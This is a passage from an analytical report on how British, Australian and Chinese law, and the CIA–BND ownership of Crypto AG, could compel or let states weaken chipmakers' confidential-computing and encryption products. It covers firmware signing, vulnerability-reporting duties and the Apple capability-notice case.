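An operator is a company that offers a telecommunications service to people in Britain, or that controls or provides a telecommunication system with a link to Britain. Since 2024, a company that controls or provides a wholly foreign system also counts if another company uses that system to serve people in Britain. A "system" includes its apparatus, and "communication" covers data of any kind, including signals between machines. In its *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025), the Home Office describes the definitions as "intentionally broad". It includes cloud services in them, and hotels and airport lounges that give guests access to communications may also qualify.

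A firm that only sells processors can argue that it supplies a part and does not provide a system. The government could answer, as US prosecutors did about Apple, that signing the firmware gives the firm continuing control. The firm has the better argument, because under the government's reading most companies that sell updatable computer parts would be telecommunications operators. The examples in the code are all businesses that give people a connection or an online service.

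A firm that also runs an attestation service is more exposed to a notice, since it answers requests over the internet from customers in Britain. But the Home Office treats website providers as operators only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service, so the firm could argue that a notice may cover its attestation servers but not its firmware. The regulations also exempt operators that serve 10,000 people or fewer from the duties on interception and equipment interference. A chipmaker that deals directly with only a few thousand businesses might qualify.

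The cloud provider is an easier target because it is plainly an operator. The minister could order it to keep the ability to read the protected virtual machines it rents out. The provider would reply that removing the chip's encryption is not reasonably practicable because it cannot do so. But the amended section 253 allows the minister to give a notice to one operator to secure the capability of another. If the chipmaker also counted as an operator, the minister could order it to supply the firmware the provider lacked.

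The minister can also issue a national security notice requiring an operator to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. A commissioner must approve the notice, its main purpose cannot be something that needs a warrant, and it applies only to operators in the United Kingdom. It would therefore matter most to a chipmaker based in Britain.

### Apple's dispute with the British government

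The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had given Apple a capability notice in January. Privacy International, which is challenging such notices, says in its timeline *PI Apple TCN Challenge* that the order reportedly required Apple to be able to provide any data stored on iCloud by users anywhere in the world.

The notice conflicted with Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys for most data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data. With iCloud's standard protection, Apple keeps the keys and can decrypt the data in response to a warrant. Later in February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It kept the feature everywhere else.

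Apple also brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. On 7 April 2025 the tribunal ruled that the public could know that Apple was suing the home secretary and that the case concerned capability notices. The judges did not confirm that Apple had received one.

American officials objected to the notice's reach. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' encrypted data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed.

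Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal ruled on secrecy again, and this time it confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) describes press reports that cited British officials. It also describes a letter from two members of the US Congress, which said that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but not discuss the matter further with Congress. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from chambers with barristers on both sides of the case, the judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings. They concluded that it had not shown how official confirmation would damage national security.

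The text of the notice is still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and the judges can decide the first two entirely in public (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). These are whether the power extends to interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on the second, the government could try to stop cloud companies from offering British customers a protected virtual machine that nobody else can open.

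A government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This fairly describes iCloud's standard protection, where Apple has the keys, but it is misleading for Advanced Data Protection, which Apple would have to redesign or withdraw to regain access. A government could apply the same reasoning to a chipmaker that deleted secrets it had previously kept.

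### Australia's three kinds of request and notice

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 names far more kinds of company than the British Act and puts a clearer limit on what agencies can demand.

| Tool | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | An intelligence or police agency | Asks for voluntary help, with protection from civil lawsuits |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of ASIO, the domestic security service, or of a police or crime agency | Orders help that the company can already give |
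| Technical capability notice | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval | Orders the company to build a new capability |

The Act covers companies that make or supply components for network facilities or for customers' equipment likely to be used in Australia. It also covers corporations that supply data processing devices, or that develop or update software for computers connected to an Australian network. A chipmaker whose products run in Australian data centres would have little chance of arguing that none of these categories applies to it, even if it has no office there.

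A company that refuses a compulsory notice risks a civil penalty, which was up to about A$10 million when the Act passed. It has a defence if complying in a foreign country would break that country's law. An agency cannot use a notice in place of a warrant it would otherwise need.

In the Act's first 19 months, to June 2020, police and crime agencies reported 18 voluntary requests and no compulsory notices. These figures leave out the intelligence agencies and are too old to show current practice. They are also weak evidence that companies were free to refuse, because a company that receives a request knows a notice may follow.

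### Is firmware for one device a "systemic weakness"?

No Australian request or notice may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person, unless that weakness creates a material risk that an unauthorised party could access somebody else's secure information.

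Suppose an Australian agency has a warrant for a company that rents a protected virtual machine in Sydney, and wants the chipmaker to sign firmware that exposes the machine's memory. The firmware works only on the processor with a specific identifier, so, as with Apple's file, a thief could not use it on another device. The agency would argue that the Act permits this kind of selective weakness.

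The chipmaker could point out that several tenants may share the server, so the firmware could also expose the other tenants' data. The agency might solve this by requiring code that releases only the target's key, though the chipmaker's engineers could reasonably doubt that hastily written code would do only that. A thief who stole the firmware and studied it might also learn how to attack other chips.

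A broader objection is that signing an agency's code would undermine firmware signing itself. The Act's ban extends to making systemic methods of authentication less effective, and firmware signing is such a method. Customers install updates because they take the vendor's signature to mean that the vendor considers the code safe. If it might instead mean that an agency asked for the code, some customers will delay updates and leave flaws unpatched. The agency would answer that the signature check works as before, since the vendor did approve the file, and that lost confidence is not a technical weakness.

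The agency probably has the better reading when the chipmaker sends the firmware to one server and it cannot affect other tenants. The statutory test concerns risks to other people's information, and a single harmful signature does not by itself give anyone access to it. The answer should change if the chipmaker puts the same dormant code in an update for every server, because a whole class of products would then have the weakness, and handing over the signing key would be worse still.

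Even if the firmware is not a systemic weakness, the agency might lack the legal power to demand it. A capability notice cannot require a company to build a new ability to remove its own encryption. An assistance notice can require decryption, but only with abilities the company already has. The agency could try to get around this by writing the firmware itself and ordering the chipmaker only to sign it, which the chipmaker can already do. But the agency would first need to understand the closed code.

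The Act allows agencies to seek help in concealing covert work, but not through false or misleading statements. The chipmaker's best argument may be that it would be making such a statement if its firmware reported a normal attestation measurement while exposing the customer's memory. If a court agreed, the agency could use only methods that leave the attestation report accurate. This might not protect the customer on AMD's chips, because even an accurate report need not reveal altered firmware.

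British law has no equivalent ban on systemic weaknesses. The minister must consider the public interest in the security of telecommunication systems, but can decide that other interests outweigh it.

### Withdrawing a feature instead of weakening it

Apple's response to the first notice suggests that a vendor can also stop offering a protection in one country and leave it intact elsewhere. British users lost a strong form of encryption, but they knew it was gone, whereas secretly weakening the feature would have left them relying on a protection that no longer worked.

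Withdrawing a feature in one country satisfies a notice only if the notice is limited to people in that country. The first notice reportedly covered users worldwide, so Apple could not have fully complied by removing the feature in Britain. The later notice reportedly covers only British users, and Martin suggests that Apple in effect complied with it by withdrawing the feature. Even so, existing users had no deadline for switching the feature off as of 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on a community news site.

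The 2024 amendments could also make it harder for companies to withdraw services, because they ban changes that would reduce a company's ability to help investigators during a review. The ban would not have prevented Apple from dropping Advanced Data Protection, which increased that ability, but it could have prevented Apple from closing iCloud in Britain altogether. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, asked the Home Office to confirm that it would not unreasonably stop companies from shutting down services covered by a notice.

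A chipmaker could imitate Apple by refusing to certify processors in British data centres for confidential computing. It would need the cloud providers' help, because a chip cannot reliably detect its own location. The providers could still use the same processors for ordinary servers. They can read the data on those servers, so British investigators could obtain it by serving them with a warrant. Customers who wanted protection could rent a server in another country, but their connections would be slower and they might break rules that require them to keep data in Britain.

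Withdrawing a product from Britain would work less well for a chipmaker than for Apple because the chipmaker would still have its signing key. Apple had no keys to its users' protected data, so it could not give them to a government without changing the product. A chipmaker that leaves the British market for confidential computing can still sign firmware for a server in Dublin or Virginia, and a notice with worldwide reach could require it to do so. The chipmaker might then depend, as Apple did in 2025, on its own government to object, but that government may want the same access.

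## Chinese duties to assist and to report flaws

Chinese law requires every company and citizen to help the intelligence services, with few details of what that help may involve, whereas a British or Australian notice gives a particular company a particular task. Chinese law also requires technology companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days. The duty to help gets most of the attention, but the reporting duty may matter more for trusted hardware, because a reported flaw can give the state access to a chip without anyone having to build a backdoor.

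### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". These agencies include the state security service and the intelligence branches of the police and the army. Article 10 allows them to work in China and abroad.

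Other articles give the agencies more specific powers. With the right approval and documents, their officers may enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files. They may also install equipment in a company's buildings if necessary. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner (2017) points out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a failure to assist.

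The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and forbids them to abuse their powers. A company may report abuses to the authorities. But the law does not require a judge to approve a demand under Article 14, and it provides no procedure for challenging one in court. It also has no equivalent of Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses.

### The Cybersecurity Law

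Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law fits technology companies better. It requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" with lawful activities to protect national security or investigate crimes, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The first amendment since the law came into force in 2017 took effect on 1 January 2026, the Library of Congress's *China* (2026) reports. It raised fines and added support for AI development, but Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary, says that network operators' obligations did not change.

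A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, and a network can be any system of computers that stores or exchanges information. A chipmaker with an office in China would therefore qualify, even if it did not run an attestation service. Article 30 does not limit the duty to help to the network that makes the company an operator, so the police could argue that the duty includes signing firmware for someone else's server.

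The official fine for refusing is too small to make a large Chinese chipmaker feel it has to comply. *ネットワーク安全法* (2026), a translation of China's Cybersecurity Law by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, lists a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000) for a company that persists after an order to comply, and up to 100,000 yuan for the managers responsible. By comparison, the US government sought more than three times the maximum corporate fine from Yahoo for each day it refused.

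In 2019 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the Cybersecurity Law obliges Huawei and other Chinese companies to give their government access to data, according to CNAS's *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party* (2019). Article 30 covers technical help of any kind, which could go beyond access to data, but only for the two purposes it lists. It does not directly require companies to give access to data.

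A company that wanted to resist could cite Article 24, which forbids providers of network products from installing "malicious programs". But the law doesn't define the term, and an agency that had asked for a backdoor would presumably deny that it was malicious.

### The Cryptography Law

The Cryptography Law of 2019 contains the clearest protection for vendors. It covers "commercial cryptography", which China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Commercial Cryptography* (2023) defines as technology, products and services that protect or authenticate information other than state secrets. This would normally include the encryption in a cloud processor.

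Article 31 of the *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2019) bars officials from requiring commercial cryptography companies, or the laboratories that test their products, to reveal "source code or other cryptography-related proprietary information". The State Council, China's cabinet, repeated this ban in the revised commercial cryptography regulations it issued in April 2023.

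The ban probably protects companies more from regulators than from intelligence agencies. It appears in an article about supervising the industry, and *The New Chinese Encryption Regime*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes it as a limit on what regulators may demand during supervision. An intelligence agency could argue that it was acting under a different law. A chipmaker could reasonably call a signing key proprietary information, but the ban would not help if the agency let the chipmaker keep the key and ordered it to sign something.

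The Cryptography Law also gives officials some control over sales. Products that affect national security or the public interest may need testing and certification, and some encryption products need an import licence. Products for mass consumption are exempt from the licence, but this exemption might not cover server processors.

### Could a Chinese company refuse?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, has argued most publicly that these laws do not require backdoors. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets out four of its claims:

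- No Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor.
- Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests.
- The National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- The authorities may demand help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

The first claim is correct if it means that no statute mentions backdoors. Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, called it "disingenuous" because it does not address what cooperation includes. Zhong Lun answered that the intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities", and that such activities would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, according to a commentary page called *Huawei*.

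Huawei told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance found the analysis sound, but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, from Sinopsis, a project that studies China's influence abroad, adds that one of the opinion's two authors belonged to the Communist Party and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment and prison. These are reasons to distrust the opinion as independent advice, but they don't make its reading of the statutes wrong.

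Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, published a reply in March 2019. He noted that the opinion considered demands from the central government but not from provincial and local ones. His main objection was that the wording of the law does not constrain the state, because officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution and the courts will not stop them. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state". He also rejected the claim about foreign subsidiaries, because the authorities can give orders to the Chinese parent company, which controls the subsidiaries.

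Huawei then filed a rebuttal calling Clarke's interpretation unsupported by evidence. It argued that a company could sue under China's Administrative Procedure Law if officials ordered it to install spyware, and pointed to a public directory with millions of cases in which companies had challenged official acts.

Those cases show that Chinese companies do sue the government, but a dispute over a permit is very different from a refusal to help state security. Yang found no public example of a company defying such a request, other than by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese law firm said there was no legal way to defy one. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare in China, so the lack of published precedent is normal.

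The lack of known cases is weak evidence for either side, since there would be none whether the state made no demands or every company obeyed. But a company can rely on a narrow reading of the law only if an independent court will enforce it. Nobody has shown that a Chinese chipmaker could find such a court, so Clarke's position is stronger on the question that matters to customers. This supports the argument's third premise, that the vendor cannot effectively refuse, but it does not show that China has ordered any particular chipmaker to install a backdoor.

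### The two-day reporting rule

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to fix flaws in their products, tell users and report to the authorities "in accordance with regulations". Those regulations arrived in July 2021, when China's cyberspace regulator and two ministries issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. They took effect on 1 September 2021 and work as follows:

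1. A provider of hardware or software in China discovers or learns of a flaw in its product. It must immediately confirm the flaw and assess how dangerous it is. If the flaw comes from another company's component, it must tell that company too.
2. Within two days, the provider must report the flaw to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The report has to name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical features and likely effects.
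3. The platform passes the information to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that coordinates responses to cyberattacks.
4. The provider must repair the flaw promptly and tell affected customers how to protect themselves.

The regulations also normally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix is available. Until the flaw is public, researchers may not give details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A Chinese academic who found a flaw in an AMD processor could tell AMD, but could not warn Google or discuss the details with a colleague in Graz. The regulations encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but do not require them to.

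Under the Cybersecurity Law, a provider that fails to report a flaw can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it ignores an order to comply or if the failure causes harm. Since January 2026, the maximum fine has been 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

### How reports can reach the Ministry of State Security

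The regulations do not mention the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. But in *Sleight of Hand*, a September 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC shares flaws with partner organisations, including the MSS's Beijing bureau. Two other partners, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the security company Beijing Topsec, had past links to hacking by the Chinese military.

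Cary and Del Rosso also found that the form on the MIIT's platform required more than the regulations do, including details of how to trigger the flaw or a video showing how the reporter found it. The form also had an optional field for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. With this information, an intelligence agency could start preparing an attack much sooner than with a brief description.

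A bureau of the MSS runs a separate national vulnerability database, and security companies that join its support programme agree to supply flaws.

Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law appears to forbid using these reports for espionage. Authorities may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. But officials who break the rule face only disciplinary action, and a foreign customer has no practical way to check whether anyone has broken it. Cary and Del Rosso showed that the MSS can receive reports, but they did not trace any individual report from a company to an attack.

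### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free program that records events in other software, and a huge number of companies use it. The flaw allowed an attacker to take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

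Apache prepared a fix, and the flaw became public around 9 December. The MIIT said it learned of the flaw that day from other security organisations, 15 days after Apache did. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing threat information. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was and promised to improve its reporting.

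Alibaba Cloud may not have broken the regulations. Apache made Log4j, so Alibaba Cloud could lawfully tell it about the flaw. The two-day duty applies to a provider's own products. The ministry could have argued that Alibaba's products included Log4j, but it did not impose the statutory fine. The suspension was mild, and its main effect was probably to teach other companies that the ministry expects to hear about important flaws quickly, whoever made the product.

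### Evidence since the rule took effect

Microsoft reported in November 2022 that Chinese state hackers had increased their use of zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet. It said the increase probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. But China had also been training more hackers and buying more exploits, so the rule may explain only part of the increase.

Messages leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the government, show employees discussing police access to flaws that contestants had demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. The messages suggest that flaws disclosed for defensive reasons reach people who carry out attacks, though the flaws discussed came from a competition and not from reports under the two-day rule.

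In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. They included two groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state. The attacks began around the time Microsoft released its first fixes, and the company investigated whether details of the flaws had leaked from a programme that gives security companies, some of them Chinese, early warning of flaws. In August it stopped giving sample exploits to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. The attackers could have learned of the flaws in another way, but Microsoft evidently thought the risk of leaks serious enough to justify weakening some partners' defences.

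### The European Union's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. China allows twice as long, but its reporting duty covers far more flaws.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Any confirmed flaw in the provider's product | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting |
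| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| First recipient | The MIIT | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Sharing before publication | No details to foreigners except the product's maker | No comparable ban |

More than 50 security experts criticised the European plan in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live collection of unfixed flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and hackers could steal. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks. The main change made in response was to let a national team delay sharing a report with other countries on security grounds.

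The critics are right that every additional recipient could leak a report. But a European report is due only after at least one attacker has started using the flaw, so a government that receives it gains no exclusive advantage. A Chinese report may describe a flaw known only to the company and the discoverer, which is far more valuable to an intelligence service.

If both rules had been in force and applied to AMD when Google reported the EntrySign flaw in AMD's processors, the Chinese rule would have required AMD to report it by 27 September 2024, 81 days before AMD's business customers received a fix and 129 days before the public announcement. The European rule would have required a report during that time only if AMD had learned of an attack that used the flaw.

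### Early knowledge and planted flaws

A working flaw lets an attacker break into a protected virtual machine whether an engineer created it by mistake or on orders. For the state, learning about an accidental flaw early has advantages over planting one. Nobody at the vendor has to write harmful code or keep a secret, and if the flaw becomes public, it looks like the ordinary mistake it is. The state also receives reports of flaws in many companies' products without having to persuade each company separately.

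A state that relies on reported flaws cannot choose which ones it gets. Most will be too minor or too hard to exploit, and vendors will eventually fix the useful ones. A planted flaw can be designed for a particular operation and may last for years, so it is better for long-term surveillance. But a reported flaw may last long enough for the state to copy a set of model weights, especially if the flaw is in hardware, where repairs are slow.

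### Chinese and foreign chipmakers

A Chinese chipmaker is subject to all of these duties. Hygon, for example, based its first server processors on a design licensed from AMD and sells its own version of protected virtual machines, which customers verify with certificates from Hygon. The state could ask Hygon to sign altered firmware or certify a false chip, and a foreign customer could not count on Hygon to refuse or to be able to disclose what had happened. Hygon must also report flaws to the MIIT within two days. Its products may still protect a customer from the cloud provider's staff or criminals, but not reliably from the Chinese state.

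A foreign chipmaker's exposure to these laws depends on what it keeps in China. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all employ people there. The NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese citizens who work locally for American companies to assist intelligence work. Clarke's point about ownership helps these companies, because a Chinese subsidiary cannot give orders to its American parent. The state can demand only what the local staff can reach. If they cannot use the signing keys or change firmware without review abroad, they can supply only information, though this could include details of unfixed flaws.

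The two-day rule applies to providers within China, so it is less clear whether it covers these companies. A subsidiary that sells processors there would probably qualify as a provider. It could argue that it did not know about a flaw that only the parent's security team had seen, but that argument would fail once the parent told its Chinese engineers. Cary and Del Rosso found signs that some foreign companies with operations in China were already complying with the rule.

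Even a chipmaker with no staff in China may be unable to keep a flaw from the ministry. During an embargo, computer makers and cloud companies often learn of a serious flaw before the public does. In January 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in its processors before it told the US government. The reporting rule did not exist then, but a Chinese server maker that received such a warning today would have two days to report the flaw, because it would be a flaw in the company's own product.

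A chipmaker could leave Chinese companies out of these early warnings, as Microsoft partly did in 2025. Those companies' customers, including foreign companies that use Lenovo servers or rent machines from Alibaba Cloud, would then remain vulnerable for longer.

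## Secret ownership of a vendor: Crypto AG

The laws described so far let a state make demands of a company that someone else controls. A state that secretly owns a company through intermediaries needs no legal order, because it chooses the managers and decides what they build. Nobody with the authority to refuse is independent of the state. An open government shareholding is different, because customers can take it into account.

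The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it in 1970. The details became public in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on a CIA history of the operation and a German oral history. The Post's article, *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), warns that both histories carry the biases of the people who ran the operation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic but found that it contained errors about Switzerland (GPDel, *Fall Crypto AG*, 2020).

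### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune from the M-209, a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed the CX-52, whose wheels moved irregularly, and American codebreakers could barely break it. He reached an informal agreement with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and an old friend, over dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and sell older, weaker models to everyone else. In return he would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales.

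*Operation RUBICON*, a history by the founders of Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher machines, says that American officials twice rejected Friedman's terms but Hagelin acted as if they had agreed. He liked the United States, hoped for more orders, and knew that the US government could ruin his sales by flooding the market with surplus M-209s. In 1960 the CIA turned the understanding into a written agreement and began paying him.

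By the mid-1960s customers wanted electronic machines. Crypto AG had almost no experience with electronics, so the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the encryption for its first electronic model, the H-460. American intelligence was therefore weakening the company's products several years before it owned any shares.

Hagelin was nearly 80 by the end of the decade, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. French intelligence and West Germany's BND had already offered to buy it. The CIA joined the BND's bid, insisted on excluding the French, and the two agencies split the price of 25 million Swiss francs (about $5.75 million) equally.

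The buyers used bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so no register lists the owner. According to Crypto Museum, a Liechtenstein law firm thought it was acting for a German trust company. The trust company thought its client was the West German government's property office, which was a front for the BND. The BND then passed half the shares to the CIA without telling any of these intermediaries. If anyone asked too many questions, the engineering company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG, would pretend to be the owner.

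The BND sold its half to the CIA for about $17 million and left the operation in 1994. Miller reports that the CIA kept the company until 2018, when it sold off the assets.

### How the agencies weakened the machines

An electronic cipher machine of this period produced a long stream of bits, called a key stream, and combined it with the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. Crypto AG's machines made their key streams with shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step it outputs the bit at one end, moves the others along and fills the empty cell:

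new bit = sum of the bits in certain chosen cells (mod 2)

"Mod 2" means that 1 + 1 gives 0. A register with 16 cells can produce at most 65,535 bits before it repeats, and a poor choice of cells makes it repeat much sooner. Designers therefore combined several registers to get longer and less predictable streams.

Repetition is dangerous because a codebreaker who finds two messages encrypted with the same stretch of key stream can add them together:

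(message A + key stream) + (message B + key stream) = message A + message B (mod 2)

The key stream cancels out, and ordinary language is predictable enough that the codebreaker can often work out both messages. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a skilled designer could make a circuit whose output looked random and endless but repeated often enough for the NSA to solve it, and he applied this idea to the H-460. Nobody has published the machine's exact circuits, and Crypto Museum's *H-460* still carries a request to readers for a detailed description.

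The NSA still had to intercept the messages and use powerful computers to decrypt them, but the weakness sometimes reduced months of work to seconds. At least one product had a cruder backdoor. The CSE-280, which encrypted speech, hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and weak ones to the rest. The approved list originally included all of NATO plus Sweden and Switzerland, but the Americans kept removing allies such as Italy, Spain and Turkey, over German objections. The agencies also rewrote the instruction manuals so that some customers would set up the same machine less securely.

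According to the German history, a weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". The altered random number generator that Becker and colleagues built would meet the first condition. The second is easy to meet because customers already expect security products to contain genuine mistakes, such as ROCA and EntrySign.

The operation greatly increased the share of encrypted traffic the NSA could read. Crypto Museum reports that in 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted, and estimates that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less. By 1980 the NSA could read 96% of the traffic from electronic machines whose design the two agencies had influenced, but only about 7% of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, an independent Swiss competitor.

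The owners could not keep this access to themselves. The Dutch navy learned to read Crypto AG machines and shared its methods with Britain during the Falklands War of 1982. From 1984, Cuba could probably read at least some H-460 traffic, and in 1988 it gave its method to East Germany's secret police. A state that weakens a product may therefore expose the product's customers to the state's enemies.

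### Engineers who noticed

Crypto AG had about 180 employees when the agencies bought it and more than 250 a few years later. The chief executives knew who owned it, but only one member of the first board did. Managers let the engineers believe that the strange algorithms they received came from Siemens.

The people who understood the designs were not satisfied with this explanation. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed a weakness in Syria's machines, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian messages. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in 1977. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll. Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, saying he had knowingly worked with the agencies and left for reasons of conscience.

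In 1977 a former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and were having it build flaws into exported machines. The police consulted the army's signals office, which took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. Although its specialists knew what to look for, the office reported a year later that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. It had noticed that the circuit did not match the manual.

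Jürg Spörndli, an engineer at Crypto AG, worked out how to break one of the main models with 100 characters of known text. His colleague Mengia Caflisch, whom the NSA had considered "too bright to remain unwitting", designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. The factory put it into 50 machines before managers noticed. The managers sold those machines to banks, which were not intelligence targets, and restored the weak algorithm for everyone else. Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was pressuring the company, and they quietened down.

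The agencies then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor with the standing to overrule the engineers. He joined as scientific adviser around 1980, and the CIA history calls him the "irreplaceable man". He met NSA and German codebreakers every six weeks to agree on new designs, then gave them to the engineers as his own work.

### Why customers kept buying

Several governments found or strongly suspected weaknesses. The company usually replaced one weak design with another that was harder to break but still let the NSA read the messages.

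| Year | Customer | Complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt | They had found the weakness in the H-460 | A different new circuit for each customer, still readable by the NSA |
| 1978 | Yugoslavia | It had worked out how to break another model | Engineers who knew nothing of the operation supplied their own repair before the NSA could supply one |
| 1979 | Argentina | Its navy had found the flaw that Spörndli had found | Replacement chips, still readable by the NSA |
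| 1982 | Argentina | It believed that Britain had read its messages in the Falklands War | Widman blamed insecure voice scramblers and called the main machines unbreakable |

Iran had a stronger warning in 1986, when President Reagan publicly described the contents of messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the company's owners. It held him for nine months and released him after the company paid $1 million, which the BND had secretly supplied. Crypto AG fired him soon after his return. He told journalists about his suspicions, and in 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report that also featured Frutiger, whose identity was hidden.

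At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran began buying again almost immediately. Miller presents the arrest as a delayed reaction to Iran's suspicions about the machines. Crypto Museum says Iran never mentioned rigged equipment in the charges, and that the CIA later thought Iran had probably wanted to exchange Bühler for an Iranian held in Switzerland. If so, Iran's return as a customer is less surprising.

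Customers also had few good alternatives. Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western intelligence owned or influenced. Egypt eventually lost patience and bought from an Austrian company that was also on this list. The owners of Crypto AG ran smear campaigns against Gretag, a competitor, and the company bribed foreign officials. Swiss neutrality made the company's denials more believable, and replacing a whole diplomatic network was expensive. The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never buying from Crypto AG.

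The secret had partly come out long before 2020. In 1995, the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's role. Schneier (2020) commented in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that only the documents, not the backdoors, were really news. But suspicion did not end the operation, and more than a dozen countries were still using the company's products in 2020.

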